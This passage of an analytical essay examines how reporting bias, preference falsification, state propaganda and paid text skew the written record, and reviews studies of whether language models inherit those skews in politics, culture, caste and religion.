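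The drop from 16.5 to 321 is large, but 321 is still in the top 5 per cent of the list. Items that people ranked near the top also had little room to move except down. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how far they should fall, based only on the overall correlation between people and models. Across the whole list, the average rank correlation between people and a model was 0.29 (Kendall's τ). If scores are bell-shaped, this is equivalent to an ordinary correlation of sin(0.29π/2), or 0.44. People put breathing about 2.9 standard deviations above the average item, so a model should put it about 0.44 × 2.9, or 1.3, above, which is around 800th place. Breathing ranked considerably higher than this, and the universe ranked about where expected. Sex and electronics fell much further than expected, although the web covers both extensively.

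Rating data explains the low rank of sex better than reporting bias does. Raters are often told to prefer harmless answers, so sexual terms probably turn up mostly in the answers they reject. The same may be true of references to some groups of people. "Black people" ranked about 203rd on the website and 6,591st with the models, and that gap is a more serious problem than the rank of gravity.

The wording of the question probably mattered too. The website's visitors chose between two items, and a person choosing between breathing and sliced bread may well think about which one they could live without. The models scored individual answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and "breathing" is an odd answer to that even from someone who values it highly. The visitors were also volunteers with no particular reason to answer seriously, so they are not a fair sample of humanity.

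How often people write a word seems to affect how highly some models rate the thing it names. When models were asked what the greatest thing ever is, common words scored higher than rare ones as answers in most of the ten models. The effect remained clear in five of them when the words' emotional tone was held constant.

The follow-up study *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' values came only from the ratings. The researchers asked for the best or worst thing in 54 different wordings. Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about freedom and success relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma did the same for words about love and friendship. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical ratings. It shrank as they added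 ratings, and mostly disappeared after roughly 100,000 comparisons. They also found the difference in the base models, before any post-training.

Ratings and wording therefore can't explain everything, and pretraining has some effect. But this design could not have detected a general neglect of basic goods. If everybody who writes leaves out breathing, the omission will affect both Llama and Gemma, and comparing them will show no difference. A better test would ask people and base models the same question, such as what they would least like to lose, and check whether the models undervalue an item more when people seldom write about it. It is plausible that models undervalue what people find too obvious to write about, but the ranking of breathing is weak evidence for this.

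### What complaints reveal

The best objection to this is that norms do appear in writing when somebody breaks them. The complaint "He didn't even say thank you" shows that the writer expects thanks, so a reader can learn the norm even if nobody states it.

Computer scientists have used the same idea to recover facts. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that reveal what the writer assumes. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs. Gordon and Schubert used simple patterns in text to learn how often people do ordinary things such as eat a sandwich or get married. Learning the assumptions behind sentences like these would help a model predict them, and this may be part of how larger models learned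 the colour of bananas.

The objection is strongest for norms whose violation is shocking. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, and the web has plenty of text about it. The objection also holds for basic needs if enough people have gone without them. Accounts of famine show that people value food, even if well-fed people seldom mention it.

The record of complaints works less well for finding out how much a norm matters, because the number of complaints depends on how often people break the norm as well as on how much others mind. Suppose villagers care equally about clean water and about quiet on Sundays. Somebody fouls the well once every ten years, and somebody makes noise every Sunday. If each offence is equally likely to provoke a letter, the record will contain roughly 520 letters about noise for each one about the well. A learner could correct for this only if it knew how often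 each offence happened, which it can't work out from the letters alone.

Even people able and willing to write will complain only if they recognise that things could be different. A laundress who has never known an employer to apologise may value respect as much as anyone, but she is unlikely to write home that her employer did not apologise.

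## When people write what they do not think

People who know what they want and can write it down may still write nothing, or write the opposite, because they could be killed or lose their home for telling the truth. Some views take up a large part of the written record because someone with power pays to print them many times.

In the invented village, the historian had 110 texts, 72 for enclosing the common and 38 against. Suppose the landlord threatens to evict opponents, and this frightens 19 of the 38. They may write nothing, or write in favour to please him. Or suppose he instead pays a printer for 110 extra copies of one favourable letter, and all of them survive.

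| What happened | Texts for | Texts against | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wrote what they thought | 72 | 38 | 65% |
| 19 opponents kept quiet | 72 | 19 | 79% |
| 19 opponents wrote in favour | 91 | 19 | 83% |
| The landlord paid for 110 reprints | 182 | 38 | 83% |

The silence is non-ignorable selection, and the flattery is misreporting. The reprints are selection too, because they make a reader far more likely to see one person's view than anyone else's. If that person wrote the letter only for a fee, the reprints also repeat a false report.

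If half the opponents had kept quiet, a learner given that fact could correct the record by counting every opposing text twice. If those opponents had written flattery instead, it would also have to subtract 19 texts from the supporters' total. Without that subtraction, its estimate of support would be 71 per cent. Reprints are easier to correct, because someone only has to recognise the copies and delete them. But even the right correction only brings the estimate back to 65 per cent, when true support is 30 per cent, because it doesn't account for the villagers who cannot write.

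### Kuran's model of hidden opposition

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for stating in public a preference one does not hold in private. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he used it to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including people who had worked to bring them about.

In the model, a government stands for position 0 and an opposition for position 1. Each person has a private preference *x* somewhere between them, which is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference *y*. Their satisfaction with a public position has two parts:

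$$V(y) = R(y) + N(1 - |x - y|)$$

*R* is reputation, the rewards and punishments people get for taking a side. A side with more supporters can reward and punish more. *N* is integrity, which is higher the closer people's public position is to their private one. The model leaves out how much people care who wins, because one person's support hardly affects the result.

Kuran leaves the exact shapes of *R* and *N* open. For a simple illustration, let the reward for joining a side be a constant *a* plus the share of people expected to be on it, and let integrity equal closeness. If people expect a share *S* to back the opposition, then

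$$V(0) = a + (1 - S) + (1 - x), \qquad V(1) = a + S + x$$

A person will oppose the government when their private preference *x* is greater than 1 − *S*, where *S* is the share of others they expect to oppose it. Someone with a private preference of 0.9 will oppose it once they expect more than 10 per cent of others to do so, and someone at 0.6 will wait for more than 40 per cent. If everyone expects no opposition, nobody gains by being the first to oppose the government. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population privately holds the most hostile view possible, and the government still has unanimous public support.

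Small differences in courage can then have large effects. Suppose ten tenants all privately oppose enclosure, but each will say so only after a certain number of the others have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described such thresholds in 1978.

| Number of others who must speak first, for each tenant | Tenants who end up speaking |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
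| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

In the first row, nobody speaks because nobody is willing to start. In the second, one tenant is slightly bolder and speaks, which is enough for the tenant with a threshold of one, and so on until all ten have spoken. In the third, the tenant who would have spoken second is slightly more timid, so only one tenant speaks. The tenants in the last row are on average the most willing to speak, but none of them does because each is waiting for others. Private opinion is the same in every row, so a historian who counted letters would see unanimous opposition in one village and none in another where people held the same views.

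Kuran's evidence from Iran suggests how well people can hide their views. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini declared in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argued that people in Eastern Europe had likewise hidden their dislike of communist rule so well that they misled one another about the chances of an uprising. When Poland held something close to a secret ballot in June 1989, the opposition won 99 of the 100 Senate seats.

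Surprise alone is weaker evidence, because people may also change their minds during a revolution. In *#MeToo as a revolutionary cascade*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that such movements transform preferences as well as reveal them. Texts written after a revolution do not settle whether people changed their minds or had hidden their views. Many of the Shah's supporters went over to Khomeini as the Shah's position weakened, and afterwards they had good reason to write as if they had always supported Khomeini.

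### Public and hidden transcripts

In Kuran's model, people hide their views even from their peers. The political scientist James Scott, by contrast, thought that peasants, slaves and servants usually know quite well what their neighbours think. In *Domination and the arts of resistance*, Scott (1990) distinguished the public transcript, which is how subordinates and the people who dominate them deal with each other openly, from the hidden transcript, which is what each group says when the other cannot hear. He expected subordinates' public behaviour to become more stereotyped as the gap in power widened. If he was right, the deferential letters of the most oppressed people are the least informative about what they wanted.

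Scott's *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* (1989) gives an example from Malaysian villages where he did fieldwork. From 1960 the authorities required farmers to register their land and hand over a tenth of the harvest as an Islamic tithe. Some farmers never registered. Others understated their acreage, or delivered damp rice mixed with straw and stones. The state received less than a fifth of what the law required, but nobody rioted, petitioned or demonstrated.

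An AI that learned only from the official paperwork would find no complaints about the tax, and registers that listed farms as smaller than they were. The farmers had withheld their views by not petitioning, and had misreported their acreage. Most of them still gave tithe gifts voluntarily to poor relatives, neighbours and religious teachers. They objected to the official tax because it spared rich landlords and businessmen, and because not one sack had come back to the village for the poor. An AI that noticed the missing rice without knowing this might conclude that the farmers were stingy.

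Quiet resistance of this kind leaves few documents because people design it to escape notice. Open movements leave manifestos, minutes and police reports, so the record contains much more about people who could risk opposing their rulers openly. Scott notes that English poachers had every reason to hide their associations from historians as well as from the authorities.

If Scott is right, a patient listener could collect the missing views from gossip, songs and jokes, but if Kuran is right, many people never told anyone what they thought. Even talk in the village tavern would have to be treated with care, because equals also put pressure on each other. A tenant who thought the landlord fair might be wise not to say so there.

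### People paid to write about the good

Jessica Taylor, a researcher in AI alignment, argues that the way academics earn a living makes it risky for a machine to give extra weight to the work of philosophers and theologians. Doing so might otherwise be reasonable, because they write about values more explicitly than almost anyone. But an academic who publishes on what is good needs a salary, an education and conclusions that colleagues will approve of. If people would lose their jobs for defending a heretical account of goodness, few papers will defend one, whatever philosophers privately think.

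The argument assumes that writers on ethics depend on an institution's support, and that the institution withholds it from people who reach certain conclusions, however good their reasons. Jeremy Bentham is a partial exception to the first assumption, because he did not depend on a university or a church for his living. Around 1785 he wrote an essay arguing that sex between men should not be a crime, but fear of disapproval was apparently enough to stop him from publishing it. It first appeared in print in 1978.

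The second premise was plainly true of Victorian England. Until 1871, most fellowships at Oxford and Cambridge were open only to members of the Church of England. Henry Sidgwick resigned his Cambridge fellowship in 1869 because he could no longer honestly accept the church's articles of faith. Others with similar doubts presumably kept quiet and stayed. A rule like this selects believers and also leads some people to profess beliefs they don't hold, and the published work alone does not show how much of each happened. Even so, Sidgwick's college kept him on as a lecturer, and he published *The Methods of Ethics* in 1874.

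The premise is weaker for universities today. Princeton appointed Peter Singer in 1999 despite protests over his view that parents may sometimes end the life of a severely disabled newborn. Philosophy journals reward surprising conclusions, which adds to reporting bias instead. Taylor's argument therefore applies best to people writing under a church, party or employer with a settled doctrine.

Taylor also claims more broadly that most people misstate their values most of the time. One piece of evidence is that stated values differ more between historical periods than human genes do. This would show that people misstate their values only if their real values came from their genes. Someone whose parents taught them to abhor slavery may sincerely abhor it.

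### State media in Chinese training text

Governments can do more than any university to fill the record with approved opinions. Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six studies, five of them about China, to test whether this affects language models (*State media control influences large language models*, *Nature*, 2026).

The researchers began with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Most were newspaper articles based on government scripts, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.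 When they searched for text from Chinese Wikipedia in a similar way, they found a twelfth as many matches.

This shows that the state's wording is in an open corpus. Companies might have removed it before training their models, so the second study tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers gave them the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of the state's articles. The models reproduced the next ten words almost exactly for between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the corpus. The companies had therefore very probably trained their models on such text, but a model can memorise a phrase without becoming more favourable to the government.

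The third study tested cause and effect by changing the training data. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, a small open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on scripted articles. They gave every version the same post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The original model's answer to whether China is an autocracy was yes, but after 64,000 articles the answer was that China is a democratic country.

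Other news from state-controlled media, and even ordinary Chinese web pages, also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The comparison is good evidence that scripted text has an effect of its own, but a poor guide to how large that effect would be in a commercial model. The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The articles also came at the very end of Llama 2's pretraining, when text has the most influence, whereas a company would mix them with trillions of other words.

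Outsiders cannot repeat that experiment on a commercial model, so the fourth study compared a model's answers in Chinese and English. Models draw more on Chinese text when they answer in Chinese, so state media should make those answers more favourable than English ones. The researchers put 70 questions about Chinese politics to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers to hide their original language, then asked nine human raters which answer in each pair was more favourable. The raters chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 per cent of the time. For 191 questions not about China, they chose it 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

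A fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, so the researchers' wording does not explain it. The fourth study, using a language model as the judge, also found a larger gap in larger models (88 per cent for Claude Opus and 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet).

The control questions make it unlikely that answers in Chinese are simply more positive about everything. But people who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English do, and English text has its own political leanings. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found that more than 90 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when a survey asked them directly. When the method concealed each person's answer, support was between 50 and 70 per cent. On those figures, fear explains much of the stated support, but some of it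 is probably sincere.

The sixth study covered 37 countries that each contain at least 70 per cent of their national language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its leaders and institutions compared with their answers in English. The researchers later repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries and found the same pattern, as they report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

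China is therefore probably not a special case. But this is a correlation, and countries that control their press differ from others in many ways. Their governments usually intimidate critics as well as print propaganda. Fewer people publish criticism, some publish praise they do not mean, and the state publishes more praise of its own. The country comparison measures only the combined result of these three effects, so a developer cannot use it to work out which one to correct.

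### Removing paid text

Blocking government websites would have missed most of the documents in CulturaX that matched the state's wording. Waight and colleagues traced only 12 per cent of them to a known government or news site. The rest were on other sites, where people had copied the state's wording or used the same stock phrases.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a European model instead filtered out Russian state propaganda partly by topic. They had reason to worry, because a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get into training data rather than to attract readers. But filtering by topic may also remove what ordinary Russians sincerely wrote about the war, and the corpus would then misrepresent them in a new way.

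Deleting duplicates removes reprints but misses campaigns that vary their wording. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which an organiser has an AI system write many versions of a message for real people to post from their own accounts. Some of those people may agree with every word. Whether to count their posts as evidence of their values depends on what they believe, which readers can't tell from the posts.

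State text can also make up a larger share of a web crawl when other publishers leave. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* divided state-funded media in English web crawls into outlets that governments control and independent broadcasters such as the BBC. The controlled outlets' share of state-funded media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The last jump came mainly from independent outlets blocking crawlers. Both kinds of outlet together made up only 0.19 per cent of all English pages by 2025, so the effect on a whole corpus is small, though it may matter for subjects that few other pages cover.

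### Letters, diaries and anonymous posts

Some people wrote down what they dared not say, and their private papers are the best evidence that the written record can still show what people thought. Victor Klemperer, a professor in Dresden whom the Nazis dismissed because of his Jewish origins, kept a diary until the end of the war. It records his own views and what neighbours, shopkeepers and strangers told him when they thought nobody else was listening. It shows that some Germans who said nothing in public were ashamed of how their government treated Jews.

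The diary survived because Klemperer's wife carried the pages to a friend, who hid them at great risk. Most people had no such friend, could not write well enough to keep a diary, or decided it was too dangerous. So diaries are probably rarest where people have the most to hide, even before archives lose any.

Private writing is not always more honest than public writing. In *Revolution on My Mind* (2006), the historian Jochen Hellbeck studied diaries from Stalin's Soviet Union and found people using them to become better communists. They wrote down their doubts to overcome them. A reader who took the doubts for the diarists' real views and the communism for pretense would misunderstand what they wanted. Letters are even more guarded if the writer expects a censor to open them.

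Anonymous posts are far more plentiful than diaries and much more likely to be in a training corpus. They let people criticise an employer or a government with less fear. But anonymity also suits people who want to shock, and it hides the traits a learner would need to know to weight the posts. It can also conceal that a writer is paid. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year, many of them written to look like the opinions of ordinary people.

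Private papers may be most useful where the same person's public writing also survives. If 100 officials praised a policy in speeches and 40 of them attacked it in their diaries, an AI learning from these texts would have some reason to discount similar speeches by officials who left no diary. It would have to assume that the two groups hid their views about equally often, though an official frightened enough to burn a diary probably had more to hide.

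## Whether language models inherit the distortions

The largest language models learned the usual colour of bananas from text that seldom mentions it, so training on skewed text does not necessarily give a model skewed values.

### Reproducing, amplifying and defaulting

People who call a model biased towards its training text may mean any of three things. The model may reproduce a skew in the text, expressing each view about as often as the text does. It may amplify the skew, expressing the most common view more often than the text does. Or it may have learned many views but express one by default and the others only when asked.

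Suppose developers train three models on the village's texts, 65 per cent of which favour enclosure, and then ask each model two questions many times. The percentages are invented.

| Model | Should the village enclose the common? | What would a villager who cannot write say to enclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the skew | 65% yes | 20% yes |
| Amplifies it | 95% yes | 90% yes |
| Knows other views but defaults to one | 95% yes | 20% yes |

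We can identify the model that reproduces the skew just by asking about the common, as long as somebody has measured the skew in the texts. To tell the amplifying model from the defaulting one, we also have to ask about the villagers who cannot write. The difference matters if a machine uses the model to form a prior about human preferences. The machine could get a decent prior from the defaulting model by asking about each group in turn, but the amplifying model's answers hardly differ between groups any more.

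A complete test therefore needs four measurements: how common a view is among people, how common it is in the training text, how often the model expresses it unprompted, and how the model answers when asked to speak for particular groups. Researchers have usually had two or three of them.

### Political stances in corpora and models

Few companies publish their training text, so *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, since revised) examines OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open model families whose corpora do not overlap. Two language models labelled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six training sets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5 per cent of the pretraining documents had a leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six sets, by between 1.7 and 6.3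 to one. The two highest ratios, 4.5 and 6.3, came from post-training data, and no pretraining corpus exceeded 2.6.

They then compared the stances of models and their training data on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. A corpus's stance on an issue was the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. For the village's texts on enclosure, this would be (72 − 38)/110, or 0.31. To find the models' stances, they took 239 statements from European websites that match voters with parties, gave the models 72 versions of each statement, and collected 30 answers to each version. Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the correlation between the two sets of stances averaged 0.88.

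The 0.88 correlation is less informative than it looks. Each correlation rests on eight points, and the one for Pythia could be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.93. The pretraining corpora also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably have matched a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Correlation is also unaffected by scale. If every stance were twice as strong in a model as in its corpus, the correlation would be 1, so 0.88 is as compatible with amplification as with reproduction.

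Ceron and colleagues also point out that a correlation does not show that changing the text would change the model. Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Chinese state newspapers and showed that, for one subject, changing the text did change the model.

Labelling errors also affect the ratios. In a test on news articles, the labelling models recognised 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones, which suggests that the true imbalance is larger. But about 95 per cent of documents are neutral. If the models wrongly gave a leaning to one neutral document in 100, these mistakes would make up roughly a sixth of the documents they counted as political. A separate count, using the known leanings of news outlets, found an imbalance in the same direction in three of the corpora, so at least the direction is probably right.

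Ceron and colleagues did not compare the corpora with a population, so their results don't show whether the corpora misrepresent people. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, using a survey in which political scientists had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each of 32 US Supreme Court cases. One case was about whether states could ban in-person worship during the COVID-19 pandemic. The court had ruled against a ban, and 54 per cent of respondents agreed with the ruling, including 77 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats.

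Xu's team searched five corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the ruling. They compared the average ratings with the answers of eight models. The answers of two versions of OLMo correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with the ratings for Dolma, their training corpus. Both versions, and GPT-4o, matched three of the corpora significantly better than they matched the Americans surveyed.

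The other models fit the pattern less well. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched neither its corpora nor the public. T0's only significant correlation was with the public. Llama 3 70B matched Democrats (0.48) about as well as it matched its supposed corpus (0.53), and only the OLMo models had definitely trained on the corpus the researchers searched. With 32 cases, a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value from about 0.36 to 0.80. Using a language model to rate the documents is also somewhat circular. If models share political leanings for any other reason, Llama's ratings would make the corpora look more like the models than they are.

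Still, the two studies used different issues, corpora and methods, and both found that models lean roughly the way their training text does. This is decent evidence that models inherit political skews, but it doesn't show how much those skews grow or shrink in training.

### Whose answers models resemble

The best-known evidence on culture is *Which Humans?* (2023), in which Atari, Xue and colleagues objected to the habit of comparing models with "humans" in general. Most psychology has studied people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, who are unusual by world standards. For instance, they tend to be more individualistic and less deferential to authority.

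Atari's team asked one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, which 94,278 people in 65 nations had answered, and collected 1,000 of its answers to each question. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the model's answers were less like people's answers where that distance was greater, with a correlation of −0.70.

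The researchers also gave the model a test of thinking style, which asks which two of three things belong together. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", WEIRD people tend to pair hair with beard because both are kinds of hair, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo washes hair. The model answered most like people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

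Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause, but they had no corpus to check. The model resembled a nation's people more closely when a larger share of them were online (a correlation of 0.69), as one would expect if the web were responsible. The correlation with national income was even stronger (0.85). Rich and poor countries differ in so many ways that these correlations are weak evidence for any one cause, and the company's raters may also have been WEIRD.

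A newer study tested how often 27 models mention religion, a subject that is abundant in text. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked the models for advice on everyday troubles, such as grief, infidelity and whether friends may lie to each other, and counted the answers that mentioned religion. Even a suggestion to pray or meditate counted. In every category, the models mentioned religion less often than 1,125 surveyed Americans said they would expect. The models brought it up more often for abstract questions about death or meaning than for practical ones about a marriage or an addiction, where many believers rely on it most.

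The gap is smaller than the benchmark makes it look, because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which models and people differed most. Missing text probably doesn't explain the gap. People have long written about God and grief, and when asked, any of these models will describe how a priest or an imam might console a widow. The gap seems to reflect what the models say by default. Wingate and colleagues suggest that post-training may favour secular, therapeutic advice, though they could not test this.

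### Caste and religion in GPT-4's stories

The best-known evidence that models amplify a skew comes from a study of India. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four states and compared the characters with the census. India's government groups disadvantaged citizens into scheduled castes, scheduled tribes and other backward classes, and calls everyone else the general castes. In stories from Uttar Pradesh, the general castes' share of characters exceeded their share of the population by 54 percentage points for births and 57 for deaths. The smallest excess in birth or death stories from any of the four states was 23 points, for deaths in Tamil Nadu. Hindus were overrepresented in every state.

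Seth and colleagues call this a "winner-take-all" pattern, in which a slight majority in the training text becomes near-total dominance in the output. But they compared the stories with the census, not with the training text, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they had no good information about GPT-4's training data. If most English accounts of Indian births and funerals describe well-off families, a model that merely reproduced those accounts would write the same stories. Their argument is stronger for religion, because Muslims hardly appeared in the stories even though they make up about 14 per cent of Indians and there is plenty of text about them on Wikipedia and elsewhere.

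Pretraining by itself should not produce a winner-take-all pattern. Suppose a share *p* of the relevant text describes general-caste families, and the model gives that description a probability *q*. Predicting that text as well as possible means minimising

$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The expression is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so a well-trained base model should reproduce the proportions in its training text, at least if words are sampled from the model's own probabilities.

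Users can change that last condition with a setting called temperature. At a temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves a view with a probability of 65 per cent unchanged, a temperature of one half raises it to 78, and a temperature near zero raises it to almost 100. Seth and colleagues kept the default settings, and OpenAI's usual default is 1. So if GPT-4 did amplify patterns in its training text, post-training is a likelier cause than either pretraining or the settings. There is more direct evidence of narrowing in computer code. Wu and colleagues (2024), whom Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) cite in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a model's code varied less than the code it had trained on, and even less after training on human ratings.

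The stories changed when the researchers asked for "another" one and showed the model what it had already written. General castes became too rare in the birth stories from Rajasthan and Odisha, though they remained too common in the other two states. GPT-4 could evidently write about other groups, which suggests that it had been writing about general castes by default, but it had little information about those other groups. Many of the Odisha stories called a ritual "tribal" without naming a tribe, and invented caste names were most common there, at 18 per cent.

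Weddings went the other way. Marriages between castes are still taboo in many Indian families, and GPT-4 wrote about them far more often than they happen. The model may have been choosing the bride's caste and the groom's separately. If the groups make up shares *p*ᵢ of the population, the chance that two people chosen at random come from different groups is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

With Seth and colleagues' national shares, leaving out the scheduled tribes, this comes to about two-thirds. The rates in the stories were mostly close to the formula's predictions for each state. A model like this could match the census perfectly and still misrepresent what the families in it value, because it would treat caste as a label to fill in rather than as something parents care about.

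### When four models make the same mistake

If researchers cannot inspect a corpus, they may try to infer its effects by comparing models from different companies. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether the script runs from right to left. On 172 questions, all four models were wrong. In 137 of these, they attributed to a script a feature it lacks according to the answer key.

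Fukui attributes the bias to outsiders, such as missionaries and orientalists, who wrote much of the text about little-known scripts and dwelt on the scripts' sacred uses. People who used those scripts to keep accounts wrote less that a model could read. Because the four companies work separately, Fukui traces the bias to the training text they have in common rather than to any one company's design.

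The agreement is certainly not due to chance. Given the models' accuracy on each kind of question, all four would have been wrong together about 20 times if their mistakes were independent, but this happened 172 times. Models that get a yes-or-no question wrong necessarily give the same answer. Some of the difference is probably due to scripts so obscure that any model would have to guess, and models that guess by analogy with better-known scripts will guess alike.

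A worse problem is that the answer key contains mistakes. When the key is wrong, four models that answer correctly will appear to share an error. Fukui's key, which a language model helped to compile, lists Arabic and Japanese hiragana as having no diacritics, but Arabic has marks for short vowels, and hiragana has two small strokes that turn *ka* into *ga*. The key also contains the wrong direction for Egyptian demotic, which scribes wrote from right to left. A single question, whether a script is "used for religion", accounts for 75 of the 172 errors, and Fukui admits that the answers are debatable. For instance, Mongolian and Manchu scribes copied Buddhist scriptures.

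Other researchers have run into the same problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven exam questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. In six of them, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Those were extreme cases, and most questions that all the models failed had sound official answers. Fukui's result also partly holds when the question about religion is excluded. The models still share 97 errors, compared with about four expected by chance, and they still tend to err in the same direction on the same features.

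But a genuine shared error need not come from the training text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three companies' models made similar mistakes on 568 forecasting questions, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It lists overlapping text, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes. Kim and colleagues compared many more models. In a set of 71, two models that both got a four-option question wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In another set of 349, models with the same architecture agreed about 8 percentage points more often than others, and models from the same company about 7 points more often.

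The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors also coincided, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. This could mean that the best models were trained on the same text. It could also mean that the only questions they still get wrong are those with one very plausible wrong answer, which might mislead people too.

Fukui is therefore too quick to rule out causes other than the text. The text is a plausible explanation for a script like Thaana, which Maldivians use for ordinary business and which all four models called religious. Somebody could test this by searching an open corpus for passages about Thaana and counting how many mention religious uses, such as in mosques, and how many mention everyday ones, such as shopping lists. If most mentioned everyday uses, the explanation would be wrong.

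### What post-training changes

Developers decide what goes into post-training, so it might seem to matter more than anything a model picked up from old newspapers. The mathematics allows for this. In the usual method, a reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training looks for high scores while a penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving far from where it started. The best possible solution is

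$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{answer}) \propto P_{\text{before}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{r/\beta}$$

Suppose a model favours enclosure in 65 per cent of its answers, and β is the weight on the training penalty for departing from the original model. If raters prefer answers in favour by a score difference of 2β, training will raise that share to 93 per cent. If they prefer answers against by the same amount, it will fall to 20 per cent. Raters can thus magnify or reverse a skew, but they cannot introduce a view to which the original model gave zero probability.

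The clearest evidence that post-training matters comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through post-training. At intervals, the models gave open-ended answers to 550 questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

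Training on example answers changed the models quickly. After training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, a small Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral about immigration, and this shift happened within the first tenth of the training. After the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, it was hardly more neutral, and its support for immigration rose by 15 points. Developers often choose between these two popular datasets for reasons unrelated to values, yet the choice affected the model's attitude to immigration.

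Later training on people's preferences usually changed the models' attitudes less, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard data express much the same values. However, one method made models 27 points more supportive on climate change. This stage also changed the models' attitudes when Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that clearly differed in values.

However, they did not study pretraining, and base models are not good at answering questions, so some of the early change may just be the model learning to answer. The most recent experiment of this kind, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), compares five ways of post-training a model but also does not score the base models. These experiments can show that post-training matters, but not that it matters more than pretraining.

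Researchers who examine base models find that much of what appears in later versions is already present. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo's base model leaned the same way on the eight policy issues as its later versions, and that the correlation between its leanings and those of its training text rose only from about 0.91 to 0.96 after training on examples. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) searched several families of models for internal patterns that correspond to moral language. It found that the base models already had these patterns and that post-training strengthened or weakened some without introducing new ones. Christian and colleagues likewise traced differences between reward models to the base models.

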